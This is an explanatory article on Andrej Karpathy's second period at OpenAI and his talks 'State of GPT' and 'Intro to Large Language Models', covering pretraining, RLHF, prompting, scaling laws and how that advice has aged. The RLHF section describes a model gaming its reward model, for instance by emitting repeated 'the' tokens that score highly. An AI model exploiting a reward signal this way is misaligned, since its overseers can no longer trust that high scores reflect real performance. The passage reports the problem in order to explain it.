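# Andrej Karpathy at OpenAI, 2023–2024, and his talks explaining large language models

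## Karpathy's second period at OpenAI

Andrej Karpathy is an AI researcher and teacher who has worked twice at OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT. He was a founding member in 2015, left in 2017 to run AI at the carmaker Tesla, returned in February 2023 and left again in February 2024. Little is public about his work inside the company during that second period. Most people know it through two explanations of large language models that he gave alongside the job: "State of GPT", a talk at Microsoft's Build conference in May 2023, and "Intro to Large Language Models", an hour-long video from November 2023.

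A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text, which lets it generate text. These pieces, called tokens, are chunks of text, often parts of words, that the model handles as integers. Training adjusts the model's parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that determine its output. The context window is the limited stretch of tokens the model can take into account at once. Karpathy later told Dwarkesh Patel, in the interview *Andrej Karpathy*, that knowledge in the weights is like a hazy recollection of something read a year ago, while text in the context window is more like working memory. An LLM asked about a book from memory will get it roughly right, but it does much better with the chapter in its context window. Pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, produces a base model, which continues documents and does not reliably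 answer questions. Further training turns the base model into an assistant model that responds helpfully to requests.

### The return in February 2023

During his first period at OpenAI, Karpathy tried to build an agent that could operate web pages with a keyboard and mouse. Much of the field was then training programs to play games by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). He told Patel that he had doubted games would lead to general intelligence and had wanted "something like an accountant", a system that does office work in the real digital world. The project failed because an agent that starts out pressing keys more or less at random almost never completes a task, so it receives almost no rewards to learn from. In his view, the attempt came far too early because such an agent needs a language model first.

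At Tesla, Karpathy led the computer vision team for Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system. He has said the job included labelling data in-house, training the networks and running them on Tesla's own chip. He began a four-month sabbatical in March 2022 and announced in July that he would not return. According to Electrek, he wanted to spend time on technical work in AI, open source and education.

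Karpathy announced his return to OpenAI in a post on 9 February 2023, about ten weeks after the company released ChatGPT. In the post, which Analytics Drift's *Former Tesla AI Director Andrej Karpathy rejoins OpenAI* reproduced, he wrote that he was "very inspired by the impact of their work", that he had benefited from it himself, and that the future potential was especially exciting. He did not mention a role or project.

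### What he worked on

Karpathy has described the year in two ways on his website. In January 2025 the entry read, "Built a small team, improved GPT-4 on ChatGPT." GPT-4 was the LLM that OpenAI had launched in March 2023 and offered to ChatGPT's paying users. By November 2026 he had changed the entry to say that he had "built a new team working on midtraining and synthetic data generation". The two descriptions are compatible, since the first gives the result and the second the method. Neither identifies the team's members, the data they made or the version of GPT-4 they improved.

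Midtraining is the training between pretraining and the final assistant stages, usually on smaller and better-chosen data. It uses the same procedure as pretraining but different text. The model predicts the next token, and the training program compares the prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable next time. Pretraining uses an enormous number of documents, many of them poor. For midtraining, which begins after the model has learned the general patterns of language, developers might choose worked mathematics, good code, long documents or recent material.

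Synthetic data is training text that a model has generated. A team might ask a strong model for thousands of problems with worked solutions, discard those with wrong answers, and train on the rest. This helps where human examples are scarce or expensive. The web has plenty of finished essays and programs, for example, but far fewer records of someone carrying out an awkward request from start to finish. Filtering the text matters at least as much as generating it, because the method has well-known weaknesses. Mistakes that survive the filter go into the next model, and generated text tends to be less varied than human text, so a model trained carelessly on it can become narrower too.

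How such work could have improved GPT-4 in ChatGPT must be inferred from the dates and the meaning of the two terms. OpenAI launched GPT-4 less than five weeks after Karpathy came back, too soon for him to have had much to do with its original pretraining, so the improvement he claimed was most likely to a later version. To make that version, OpenAI could have continued training the existing parameters on text selected or generated to address a known weakness, repeated the assistant stages, tested the result against the old version, and put the new one into ChatGPT under the same name. This route is plausible and would have been much cheaper than a fresh pretraining run. The team could also have spent part of its time on models that OpenAI released after he left.

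In February 2024, The Hindu relayed a report by The Information, a technology news site, that Karpathy had been developing an AI assistant with Bob McGrew, OpenAI's research chief. A machine-translated Chinese article, Xinzhiyuan's *OpenAI co-founder Karpathy has left his job again*, adds that OpenAI wanted software that could take over complicated office chores, such as completing an expense report and recording it in the company's accounts. The article's wording makes it hard to tell whether expense reports were Karpathy's own project or an example of what the company hoped to do eventually.

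The Decoder's *Leading AI researcher Andrej Karpathy leaves OpenAI* mentioned a rumour that Karpathy was working on a personal assistant like JARVIS, the artificial butler in the Iron Man films. According to Bawaba AI, Karpathy had written in his profile on X, formerly Twitter, that he was building a kind of Jarvis at OpenAI. If so, the rumour began with him and is better evidence than most rumours. But the profile line is reported second-hand, and he may have meant it half as a joke.

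The assistant and the training work could have been part of the same job. An LLM has to learn to fill in forms from examples, and the web has few such examples, so a team that generates synthetic data would be a natural place to make them. An assistant for expense reports would also have been very close to the accountant-like agent Karpathy had wanted in his first period, but built on a language model. However, nobody has publicly documented a link between the assistant and the training work. Karpathy himself described a small team, work on training data and a better GPT-4. The only source for his collaboration with McGrew is one original report, which the other outlets repeated.

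### A small program and two talks

In July 2023, days after Meta released Llama 2, an LLM whose parameters anyone could download, Karpathy published llama2.c. The program, written in C and about 500 lines long in its first version, runs models built like Llama 2 without a machine-learning library. It reads the parameters from a file, turns the prompt into tokens and computes a probability for every token that could come next. It then picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Karpathy trained very small models of the same design on simple children's stories so that the program would run quickly on a laptop.

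llama2.c was useful for teaching, not for running a commercial chatbot. A programmer could read the whole program in an afternoon and see that generating text takes surprisingly little code, and that nearly everything the model has learned is in the file of parameters. OpenAI had not published GPT-4's parameters or even its size, but by using Meta's Llama 2 design, Karpathy could show every line of code without revealing any of his employer's work. The November video opens with the same division between a file of parameters and a short program that runs it.

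Karpathy gave the first of the two talks, "State of GPT", to software developers at Build, Microsoft's annual developer conference. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor and was putting OpenAI's models into its own products. Many people in the audience were already writing software on top of GPT-4 or soon would be, so the talk covers how assistants are trained and then how to get good work out of them. Here too he relied on published figures from other models, chiefly Meta's first LLaMA and OpenAI's older GPT-3.

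Xinzhiyuan reports that Karpathy also spoke about agents at an event around July 2023. He recalled that when he started at OpenAI, the fashion was to improve agents with reinforcement learning, often on Atari-style games. The results were disappointing, and he and OpenAI changed direction. By 2023 he thought agents were promising again, and he pointed out that hardly anyone still approached them in the old way. He repeated this view to Patel two years later, and it makes the press reports about an assistant somewhat easier to believe.

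The November video began as a talk Karpathy gave at the AI Security Summit, which is why it has a part on security. Nobody had recorded the talk, but several people told him afterwards that they had liked it. He had already spent a long weekend on the slides, so he adjusted them a little, recorded the talk in his hotel room over the Thanksgiving break and put it on YouTube. He meant the video for a general audience, and included his comparison of an LLM to the core of an operating system.

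Karpathy made the introductory video during a turbulent week at OpenAI. On Friday 17 November the board had dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and late on the following Tuesday, two days before Thanksgiving, the company announced that he would return. Outlook Business reports that Karpathy openly backed Altman at the time. The video's chapters cover how an LLM generates text, its training, its use of tools and attacks on it, and none is about the company's troubles. Karpathy has since made longer videos for the same audience, and his website now lists this one after them, as a video "from a longer time ago".

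### The departure in February 2024

Karpathy left OpenAI on Monday 12 February 2024. The Information first reported his departure, and he confirmed it on X the next day. *OpenAI researcher Andrej Karpathy departs firm* (Ghosh and Dastin, 2024), a Reuters report, said his immediate plan was to work on personal projects and "see what happens". He wrote that his departure was "not a result of any particular event, issue or drama". In the text that Deccan Herald printed, he added that people should keep the conspiracy theories coming because he found them highly entertaining. He also praised the team and called the company's plans very exciting.

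OpenAI's account agreed with Karpathy's. Its spokeswoman, Kayla Wood, said that he had left to pursue personal projects and thanked him for his contributions. McKay reports in *Andrej Karpathy Leaves OpenAI to Pursue Personal Projects* that a senior researcher who had worked alongside Karpathy took over his duties. That suggests the work continued, but doesn't show how far along it was.

The theories he was joking about rested mostly on the timing of his departure. He left three months after Altman's dismissal, while the position of Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had voted for it, was still unclear. Gizmodo (2024) cited these facts and the new board in calling it "fairly obvious" that something was going on with the company's researchers, and suggested that OpenAI might be moving away from research. In *Bye Bye Birdy*, Al-Sibai was surprised that Karpathy, not Sutskever, was the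 first major departure since the crisis.

None of this is evidence of a quarrel. Gizmodo offered no document or colleague's account connecting his departure with the board or Sutskever, and if Karpathy had backed Altman in November, Altman's return is unlikely to have forced him out. His polite farewell doesn't prove much either, since people often write similar posts whether they leave on good or bad terms, and OpenAI had its own reasons to want a quiet exit. What he did next is better evidence. Xinzhiyuan reported that when followers asked whether they could now expect more videos, he replied that he had started on the next one two days earlier. About a week after leaving, he published a two-hour lecture on tokenization, the step that turns text into tokens. This fits a wish for time to work on his own projects, and the interest in education he had given as a reason for leaving Tesla, though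 he may have had other reasons that he kept to himself.

In July 2024 he founded Eureka Labs, a company that applies AI to education. In May 2026 he joined Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI. According to Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026), he joined the pretraining team to help start a group that uses Anthropic's model, Claude, to speed up pretraining research.

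## State of GPT: how an assistant is trained and prompted

In *State of GPT*, Karpathy (2023) presented a four-stage training recipe: pretraining, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), reward modelling and reinforcement learning. Each stage has its own data and its own objective, the quantity that training tries to minimise or maximise. His advice on prompting follows from the recipe, because most of the oddities that prompts are written to work around come from the model's training.

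### Pretraining

Karpathy used Meta's data mix for LLaMA as his example of training data. It combines web pages scraped in bulk with smaller, better sources such as GitHub, Wikipedia and books, sampled in fixed proportions. A tokenizer turns the text into one very long list of integers. The usual method, byte pair encoding, starts from tiny pieces of text and repeatedly merges a common pair into a new token until the vocabulary has tens of thousands of entries. A token averages about three quarters of an English word.

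The training program cuts the list into rows as long as the context window, with a special marker between documents. At each position the network can use only the tokens to the left in the same row. One of Karpathy's toy rows contains "Example document 2", the marker, and "Example document 3". Near the end of that row the correct next token is number 513, which stands for the "3". GPT-3's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so the network produces 50,257 probabilities at that point, and only the one for token 513 enters the loss:

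loss = −log p(next token | earlier tokens)

If the network gives the right token a probability of 0.5, the loss at that position is 0.69, and if it gives 0.01, the loss is 4.6. An untrained network spreads its probability roughly evenly over the vocabulary, so its loss starts near 10.8. Training adjusts the parameters to lower the average loss over all positions, then moves to the next batch of rows.

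Karpathy said pretraining used 99% of the training computation, with thousands of processors running for weeks or months. The later stages needed a few processors for hours or days. The resulting base model may well respond to a request for a poem about bread and cheese with more requests of the same sort. If the text begins "Here is a poem about bread and cheese", it writes the poem. A developer can also get assistant-like answers by inventing a few exchanges between a person and a helpful assistant and putting the real question last, though Karpathy called this unreliable.

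### Judging a model by its size

Karpathy warned the audience not to judge a model by its parameter count, and compared GPT-3 with the largest LLaMA. The first two rows below are his figures, and the rest are derived from them.

| | GPT-3 (2020) | LLaMA 65B (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 175 billion | 65 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | about 1.7 | about 21.5 |
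| Training operations | about 3.2 × 10^23 | about 5.5 × 10^23 |

The last row uses a common rule of thumb, 6 × parameters × tokens. For each token, the network uses every parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition to make its prediction, and training takes about four more operations per parameter to calculate the adjustment. Karpathy's hardware figures for LLaMA allow a check of the rule. Meta used 2,048 A100 processors for 21 days, about a million processor-hours. Completing 5.5 × 10^23 operations in that time required each processor to perform about 147 trillion a second, a little under half the chip's advertised peak. That rate is believable for a well-run job, so the hardware figures are consistent with the rule.

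LLaMA has a bit over a third as many parameters as GPT-3, yet Meta used about 1.7 times as much computation to train it. Karpathy called it significantly more powerful and gave the longer training as the intuitive reason. The number of parameters indicates how much a network could store and how much computation it needs to run, but not how much text it was trained on. LLaMA also takes less computation to use, at about 130 billion operations per generated token against 350 billion for GPT-3. Total training computation isn't a complete measure either, since a factor of 1.7 is modest and some of LLaMA's lead probably came from three years of improvements in data and design.

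### From base model to assistant

For supervised fine-tuning (SFT), contractors write prompts and ideal responses, typically tens of thousands of pairs. The network still minimises −log p(next token | earlier tokens), as in pretraining, but on this small, carefully written dataset. The resulting SFT model is already a usable assistant.

The contractors follow long instructions to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but the model can learn only from what they write. Karpathy's sample response explains monopsony, a market with a single buyer, and says that research has found potential monopsonies in retail and fast food. For this claim it cites a paper on the pay of corporate executives and financial professionals, which, judging by the title, is the wrong paper. A model trained on such an example learns the form of a citation but gets no signal about whether the source supports the claim.

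Reward modelling needs a different kind of data. The SFT model writes several responses to one prompt (in Karpathy's example, three versions of a function that checks for palindromes) and contractors rank them. A copy of the network, with a special token added at the end of each response, learns to output a single score there. For every pair of responses the loss is

loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

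where r is the score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns a difference in scores into a probability. Suppose two responses score 1.2 and 0.2. If the contractors preferred the first, σ(1.0) is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If they preferred the second, the loss is 1.31, and training pushes the two scores towards the opposite order. Only differences matter, so the scores have no absolute meaning. The finished reward model is no use as an assistant, but it can score any response to any prompt without a person in the loop.

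In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the reward model is fixed. The assistant, which starts as a copy of the SFT model, writes several responses to each prompt, and the reward model scores them. Karpathy presented the update as the usual language-modelling loss on the response tokens, multiplied by the normalised score. His three example responses scored 1.0, −1.2 and 0.2. Every token in the first response becomes more probable, and every token in the third becomes slightly more probable. Tokens in the second become less probable because its score is negative. Karpathy's slide correctly shows these probabilities as "decreased", but in two transcripts of Karpathy (2023) he says that each token will get "a slightly higher probability", so he probably misspoke.

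This version leaves out a good deal, above all a penalty for drifting away from the SFT model. OpenAI's InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT whose results Karpathy showed, was closer to maximising

r(response) − β × log(p_new(response) / p_SFT(response))

where p_new and p_SFT are the probabilities that the model in training and the SFT model give to the response, and β sets the strength of the penalty. With β at 0.1, a response that has become 100 times more probable than it was under the SFT model loses about 0.46 points of reward. OpenAI's algorithm, PPO, also limited how far one update could move the model, and used another network to estimate what score to expect, so that a response gained only by beating the estimate. The penalty matters most, because the reward model is reliable only for text resembling what the contractors ranked.

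### The case for and against RLHF

The last two stages together make up reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Karpathy's first reason for using them was that they worked better, since people preferred InstructGPT's responses to those of SFT models and prompted base models. He thought there was no fully agreed explanation for this, but offered one. A contractor asked to write a good haiku about paperclips may not manage it but can easily pick the best of several, so ranking makes better use of the contractor's judgement than writing does.

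Karpathy said a drawback of RLHF is that it makes a model's output less varied, because the model concentrates its probability on fewer responses. He still preferred a base model for some jobs. For example, when he gave one a list of seven Pokémon names, it added many new ones, none of which he could find in the real series.

In August 2024, fifteen months later and after leaving OpenAI, he was much harsher, calling the reward model "just a vibe check" in a post quoted at the time by Willison (2024), a programmer who writes a weblog on LLMs. The reward model scores what looks good to human raters, which may differ from what solves the problem. Karpathy's *RLHF is just barely RL* (2024) argues that a large network imitating human taste has blind spots, and that training an assistant against it for long enough will exploit them. The assistant may start answering many prompts with "The the the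 the the the" because the reward model happens to score that highly. Adding those cases to the training data only shifts the problem to other nonsense, so developers have to stop after hundreds or thousands of steps.

In the same post, Karpathy still calls RLHF a net help, for the reason he gave in the haiku argument and with a similar example, a poem about paperclips. He adds that a strong reward model can detect when an assistant makes things up, which helps train it to be somewhat more cautious. The two accounts are compatible, and the May talk already contained a hint of the problem. Karpathy told the developers that comparing responses to a single prompt could take people hours, and the responses on his slide were code. People can pick a haiku quickly because a haiku mostly has to look good, but a hurried rater may reward a program that looks right even if it is wrong. Training on answers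 that a computer can check, which became a major stage of its own by 2025, avoids that weakness where such checks exist.

### Why models "need tokens to think"

In the second half of the talk, Karpathy imagined a blogger writing the sentence "California's population is 53 times that of Alaska." She realises she doesn't know the two populations, looks them up (39.2 million and 0.74 million) and decides to use a calculator rather than divide them in her head. She checks that 53 is plausible for the most populous state, tries an awkward phrasing and deletes it. Only the finished sentence goes into the training data, without any of this work.

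An LLM generates the sentence one token at a time, with roughly the same computation for each. Karpathy gave about 80 layers as the depth of such a network, which is not much for a hard problem. If the model goes straight to "53", it has to recall two populations and divide them in the computation for a token or two, the same amount it spends on "that" and "of". Hence his phrase that models "need tokens to think". If it first writes out the populations and the division, each intermediate result goes into the context window, where later tokens can draw on it. A hundred tokens of working give the model about a hundred times as much computation before it commits to an answer. (Karpathy also said that a model showing its work does less computation per token. Strictly, the computation per token stays the same, and each token has less of the problem to settle.)

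Several of his techniques follow from this. The simplest is to add "Let's think step by step" to the prompt, or to include a few examples with the working shown. Another is to run the prompt several times and take the majority answer. The model picks each token partly at random and can't delete it, so one unlucky choice can spoil everything after it. Voting helps if the errors are mostly independent. On a yes-or-no question that a model gets right 60% of the time, a vote of five independent attempts is right about 68% of the time, but at 40% the vote lowers accuracy. A third technique is to ask the model to check its answer, which it would not do unprompted. GPT-4 might produce a rhyming poem when asked for one that doesn't rhyme, and then correctly answer "no" when asked whether it had met the assignment.

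Tools handle tasks that the model does badly. Karpathy suggested stating in the prompt that the model is poor at mental arithmetic and explaining how to call a calculator, since it may not otherwise use one when needed. Retrieval supplies facts. A program splits documents into chunks and converts each into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts on similar subjects close together. It then converts the user's question in the same way, finds the nearest chunks and puts them into the prompt. For the blogger's sentence, it might fetch a page of census figures, and the model could copy both populations from its context window.

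Karpathy advised users to ask for high-quality answers, because pretraining text includes wrong student answers as well as expert ones, and the training objective rewards imitating both. He joked that models "don't want to succeed" and suggested prompts such as "You are a leading expert on this topic" or "Pretend you have IQ 120". He advised against asking for an IQ of 400, which might lead the model to draw on science fiction.

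He also advised developers to get the best possible performance first and cut costs afterwards. They should start with GPT-4 and a detailed prompt, written as if for a contractor who can't email back with questions, then add retrieved material, varied examples, tools and chains of several prompts. They should consider fine-tuning only after exhausting these methods, because it needs more expertise and slows every later change. He considered SFT achievable, especially with methods such as LoRA that train only a small set of parameters, but called RLHF "research territory", too unstable for most developers to build themselves.

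### How the prompting advice has aged

Asking for steps made a large difference at first. In 2022, prompts with worked steps raised scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 16% to 47%, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). On newer models, the gain depends on whether they already write out their working. In *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested three small models from 2024 on the same problems. "Let's think step by step" raised the score of Llama-3.1-8B, a general-purpose model, from 67.3% to 81.4%. Mathstral, which is tuned for mathematics, rose only from 83.8% to 86.1%, and Qwen2.5 from 88.6% to 90.9%. Worked examples written by people, which Karpathy had also recommended, helped Llama but lowered Mathstral's score to 74.2% at best, apparently because it had to copy an unfamiliar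 style.

Better prompts had almost no room to improve GPT-5's results on such problems. *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (2025) reports 97 correct answers out of 100 with a plain prompt and 99 with a step-by-step one, a difference that could easily be chance. A more elaborate prompt that had helped GPT-4o gave no benefit. There was more room for improvement on harder questions, such as those in *QuantumBench* (2025), a test on quantum science. Step-by-step prompts still clearly helped some strong models there that don't reason at length by default, GPT-4.1 most of all, but at a considerably higher cost. Results for code generation are also mixed. *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions* (Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig, 2026) found that the gains from structured prompts shrank or turned negative between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, while Qwen models continued to benefit from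 examples.

These results are stronger evidence against the phrase than against the reasoning behind it. Developers have trained newer models to write out their steps, so the instruction often adds little. A fair test of "tokens to think" has to stop the model from writing out its steps, and asking for only the answer may not be enough. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026) therefore includes a condition in which the experimenters begin the answer themselves and cut the model off after 16 more tokens.

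Later research gives less support to the expert persona. Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Personas*, tested it on nine open-weight models and 27 tasks with checkable answers. It helped or made no significant difference in 78% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the type of persona, but counting both results as successes overstates the benefit. Irrelevant details, such as a name or a favourite colour, could lower scores by almost 30 points. Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, found that accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, fell from 71.6% to 68.0% with a very short persona and to 66.3% with a long one, although personas improved format and tone in writing tasks.

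Newer models show a similar trade-off. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, gave eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the same tasks with and without a professional role. An LLM judge found that the role added expert depth in seven of the eight, but all eight got worse, by 17 to 30 points, at following explicit instructions such as a word limit or a ban on commas. A persona seems to change the kind of document the model writes, and the conventions of a cardiologist's guideline, for example, can override the user's instructions. Karpathy's explanation fits a base model, which imitates good and bad answers alike. An assistant's later training has already favoured the good ones, so a persona probably improves its answers less.

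Karpathy's advice to spend time on chains of prompts goes out of date quickly. In *What Survives the Next Model?*, Salsabil, Saha and colleagues (2026) replaced each of 35 LLM-based techniques from a leading software engineering conference with a single prompt to a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, without tools. The single prompt did better in between 37% and 63% of cases. The comparison changes the model as well as the method, so it doesn't show that the chains were useless when they were built, but it does support Karpathy's first step of using the best model available. The techniques that held up tended to give the model something it lacked, such as richer context or the output of a symbolic tool. Retrieval and tools belong to that group. Willison noted that by June 2025 Karpathy preferred the term "context engineering" to "prompt engineering" for the work of filling the context window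 with the right information.

### Low stakes and human oversight

Karpathy closed with a list of LLMs' faults, including bias, fabrication, reasoning errors, outdated knowledge and vulnerability to several kinds of attack. He recommended using LLMs for low-stakes work, always with human oversight, as sources of suggestions and as "copilots" instead of autonomous agents. AutoGPT, a popular program, let a model break a goal into tasks and work through them alone. Karpathy found it inspiring but advised against using it in practice.

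This was sound advice for 2023, and he kept to the part about agents until at least October 2025, when he told Patel that agents meant to work like an employee "just don't work". Four months later, in another post that Willison collected, he wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". He was describing programming, where tests catch many mistakes, and he had not yet joined Anthropic, which sells such agents.

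At Anthropic, agents now do far more than suggest. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), the company's study of its own staff, found that by August 2026 interactive agents were working six times as many hours as employees. As an AI developer, Anthropic is an extreme case and has an interest in showing that its product works. But the study also found a problem with human oversight, the other half of Karpathy's advice. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce, so staff now build tools to monitor the agents.

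## Intro to Large Language Models: from two files to an operating system

Karpathy's November 2023 video, *[1hr Talk] Intro to Large Language Models*, covers much of the same training recipe as the May talk, but for people who don't write software. He begins by describing an LLM as just two files, one with the parameters and one with the code to run them. Forty minutes later, he compares it to the core of a new operating system.

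### Two files and what they cost

Karpathy's example was Llama 2 70B, the largest model in Meta's Llama 2 family. It has 70 billion parameters at two bytes each, so the first file is 140 GB (Karpathy, 2023, *Intro to LLMs* slides). The second file is about 500 lines of C, as in his llama2.c.

This is nearly exact, though in practice there is also a small third file for the tokenizer's vocabulary. Karpathy said a MacBook was enough to run the model, but no MacBook then on sale had 140 GB of memory. An owner would have had to store the parameters less precisely, for example at four bits each, which takes 35 GB. He admitted that his on-screen demonstration used the 7-billion-parameter version and that the large one would be about ten times slower.

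Karpathy's slides described a training run of 6,000 GPUs for 12 days, or 1.73 million GPU-hours. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin et al., 2023) reported 1,720,320 GPU-hours, which is within half a percent. The split into GPUs and days may be Karpathy's own, since Meta's researchers discussed clusters of up to 2,000 GPUs, which would have taken about 36 days. The slides also gave a total of about 10^24 operations, close to the 8.4 × 10^23 that the 6 × parameters × tokens rule gives for Meta's 2 trillion tokens.

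Karpathy's figure of $2 million works out to about $1.16 per GPU-hour, which was cheap for renting such a chip in 2023 but plausible for a company that owned its chips. The figure covers one successful run of a single model. Meta used 3.3 million GPU-hours to pretrain the whole Llama 2 family, which would cost about $3.8 million at the same rate, not counting salaries and failed experiments. Karpathy called his own figures "rookie numbers" and said the leading models needed at least ten times as much.

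### A zip file of the internet

Karpathy compared the parameters to a zip file of the internet. Training turns about 10 TB of text into 140 GB of parameters, a ratio of about 71, which he rounded to 100.

The comparison rests on a real connection between prediction and compression. Suppose a sender and a receiver both have the same network. At each position in a text, both can calculate the same probabilities for the next token, so the sender needs to transmit only enough bits to settle which token it was. With an efficient code, a token of probability p costs

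−log2 p bits

In Karpathy's example, the network predicts "mat" after "cat sat on a" with a probability of 97%, so encoding "mat" takes about 0.04 bits. A word with a probability of 0.1% would take about 10 bits. Without any prediction, each token from Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 would take 15 bits. The pretraining loss is the same quantity with a natural logarithm, so a network with a lower loss compresses text into a smaller file.

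Karpathy said the compression was lossy. It has to be, because the parameter file has about 0.56 bits for each training token, while even a perfect predictor would need roughly 2.4 bits per token to reproduce ordinary text (an estimate from the scaling research below). The network mostly keeps what helps it predict many documents. Karpathy showed a Wikipedia page about Ruth Handler, who co-founded the toy company Mattel, and marked the words that a network could predict only if it had stored information about her.

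One serious objection is that 71 isn't a compression ratio in the usual sense, because nobody can get the text back from the parameters alone. Recovering it also takes extra bits for every token. By the same scaling research, Llama 2 70B should need about 2.8 bits per token, or about 690 GB for the whole training text. With the parameters added, a real zip file of that text would take about 830 GB, most of it outside the model, and the ratio would fall to 12.

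The comparison is also misleading because an LLM's knowledge doesn't behave like a store of documents. In Karpathy's own example, GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. Searching an archive for either name would find the same sentence. On the other hand, an assistant can fix a bug in a program that wasn't in its training data, which no archive can do.

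### Dreams

Karpathy said that a base model left to generate text "dreams" internet documents. He showed one that resembled an Amazon listing, with an invented title, author and ISBN. The network had learned that a number of about that length follows "ISBN:", so it generated one. Another document described the blacknose dace, a small fish, and was roughly correct. The network produced both in the same way, and a reader can't tell from the text which one to trust.

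In notes below the video, Karpathy added that fine-tuning doesn't fix this and only directs the dreams into "helpful assistant dreams". The assistant still predicts one token at a time, a procedure that doesn't check statements against the world. In a December 2023 post that Willison collected, Karpathy went further, writing that "hallucination is all LLMs do" and that people use the word only when the result is false.

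That is a fair description of the mechanism, but there are ways to reduce the problem. Training can make a model more likely to answer "I don't know" when it lacks the information, and Karpathy later called for models with more "cognitive self-knowledge". Putting the relevant text in the context window also helps.

### Is progress free with scale?

Karpathy said that a model's accuracy at predicting the next word was a smooth function of only two numbers, its parameters N and its training tokens D. His slide cited *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the DeepMind paper that introduced a model called Chinchilla. Its formula for the loss is

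L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

with E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. E is the unpredictability of the text itself, which no model can remove. The second term is the cost of having a limited network and the third the cost of having limited text. The table applies the formula to the models in the two talks. These are rough estimates, since Meta and OpenAI used different text and tokenizers.

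| | A/N^α | B/D^β | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 2.00 |
| LLaMA 65B | 0.09 | 0.16 | 1.94 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.08 | 0.15 | 1.92 |
| Ten times Llama 2 70B's parameters and tokens | 0.04 | 0.08 | 1.81 |

The first two rows agree with Karpathy's explanation in May of why LLaMA beat the larger GPT-3. Training the model in the last row would take a hundred times as much computation as Llama 2 70B and lower the loss by only about 0.11. Karpathy was right that the trend had not topped out, but each further step takes far more computation than the one before. The formula also does not show which abilities come with a lower loss. Karpathy acknowledged that people don't care about next-word accuracy for its own sake, and relied on its correlation with results on other tests, such as those on which GPT-4 had beaten GPT-3.5.

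His "remarkable confidence" in the predictions was somewhat too strong. For a model of 67 billion parameters, one method in the DeepMind paper gives an optimum of 1.7 trillion training tokens, while the fitted formula gives 4.1 trillion. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula's predictions get worse as models use more computation than those it was fitted to. The well-known rule of 20 tokens per parameter, as *Agentic Large Language Models* stresses, minimises only the training loss for a fixed budget. A developer with many users may prefer to train a smaller model for longer, because it is cheaper to run.

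Karpathy also said that algorithmic progress was "not necessary" and only a "very nice bonus". This is consistent with the formula, in which more parameters and text always lower the loss if the training method stays the same. But *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cites an estimate that better algorithms made computation over 10,000 times more effective in ten years, while the amount of computation grew about ten million times. Without those algorithms, developers would have needed 10,000 times as many chips for the same result. The paper's own experiments suggest that some of the improvements help only at large scale, so the effects of better algorithms and more computation are hard to separate.

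### A tool demonstration and a $2 trillion company

To demonstrate tool use, Karpathy asked ChatGPT for a table of the funding rounds of Scale AI, the data-labelling company that had run the event where he first gave the talk. Fine-tuning had taught the model to write special words when a request requires a search. The program around the model detects these words, runs the search and puts the results into the context window, and the model continues from there.

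ChatGPT found valuations for three of the five rounds. Karpathy asked it to estimate the other two from the ratios between money raised and valuation, and it used a calculator to get $70 million and $283 million. It then wrote Python code to plot the valuations on a logarithmic scale, fit a straight line and extend it. The line gave Scale a valuation of $150 billion on the day of the demonstration and $2 trillion at the end of 2025.

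In June 2025, Meta bought 49% of Scale in a deal that valued the company at about $29 billion, so the extrapolation was roughly 70 times too high. It was already far off in 2023, since investors had last valued Scale at $7.3 billion, in 2021. The tools all worked, but two of the five data points were guesses, and a straight line on a logarithmic scale is accurate only if the value keeps multiplying at the same rate. Karpathy treated the result as a joke and congratulated the team. His notes below the video recommend checking any mathematics or code that a model produces, but checking the code would not have changed the $2 trillion result.

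### Thinking for longer, and learning like AlphaGo

Karpathy had two main hopes for future models. The first was to be able to give a model 30 minutes for a question and get a more accurate answer. He drew on psychologist Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, which distinguishes System 1, the quick, automatic thinking that answers 2 + 2, from System 2, the slow, deliberate thinking that works out 17 × 24. Karpathy said LLMs had only a System 1, because they produce token after token at the same pace. His May advice to let a model write out its steps was already a partial remedy. His slide cited Tree of Thoughts, a method in which a program has the model propose several next steps, evaluates them and explores the promising ones, much as a chess program does.

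The second hope was self-improvement. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo first imitated expert players, then improved by playing against itself, with winning as the reward. Karpathy said LLMs had reached only the first stage, and that imitating people made it hard to surpass them. Language in general had no quick automatic test of a good answer, but he thought self-improvement might be possible in narrow domains that had one.

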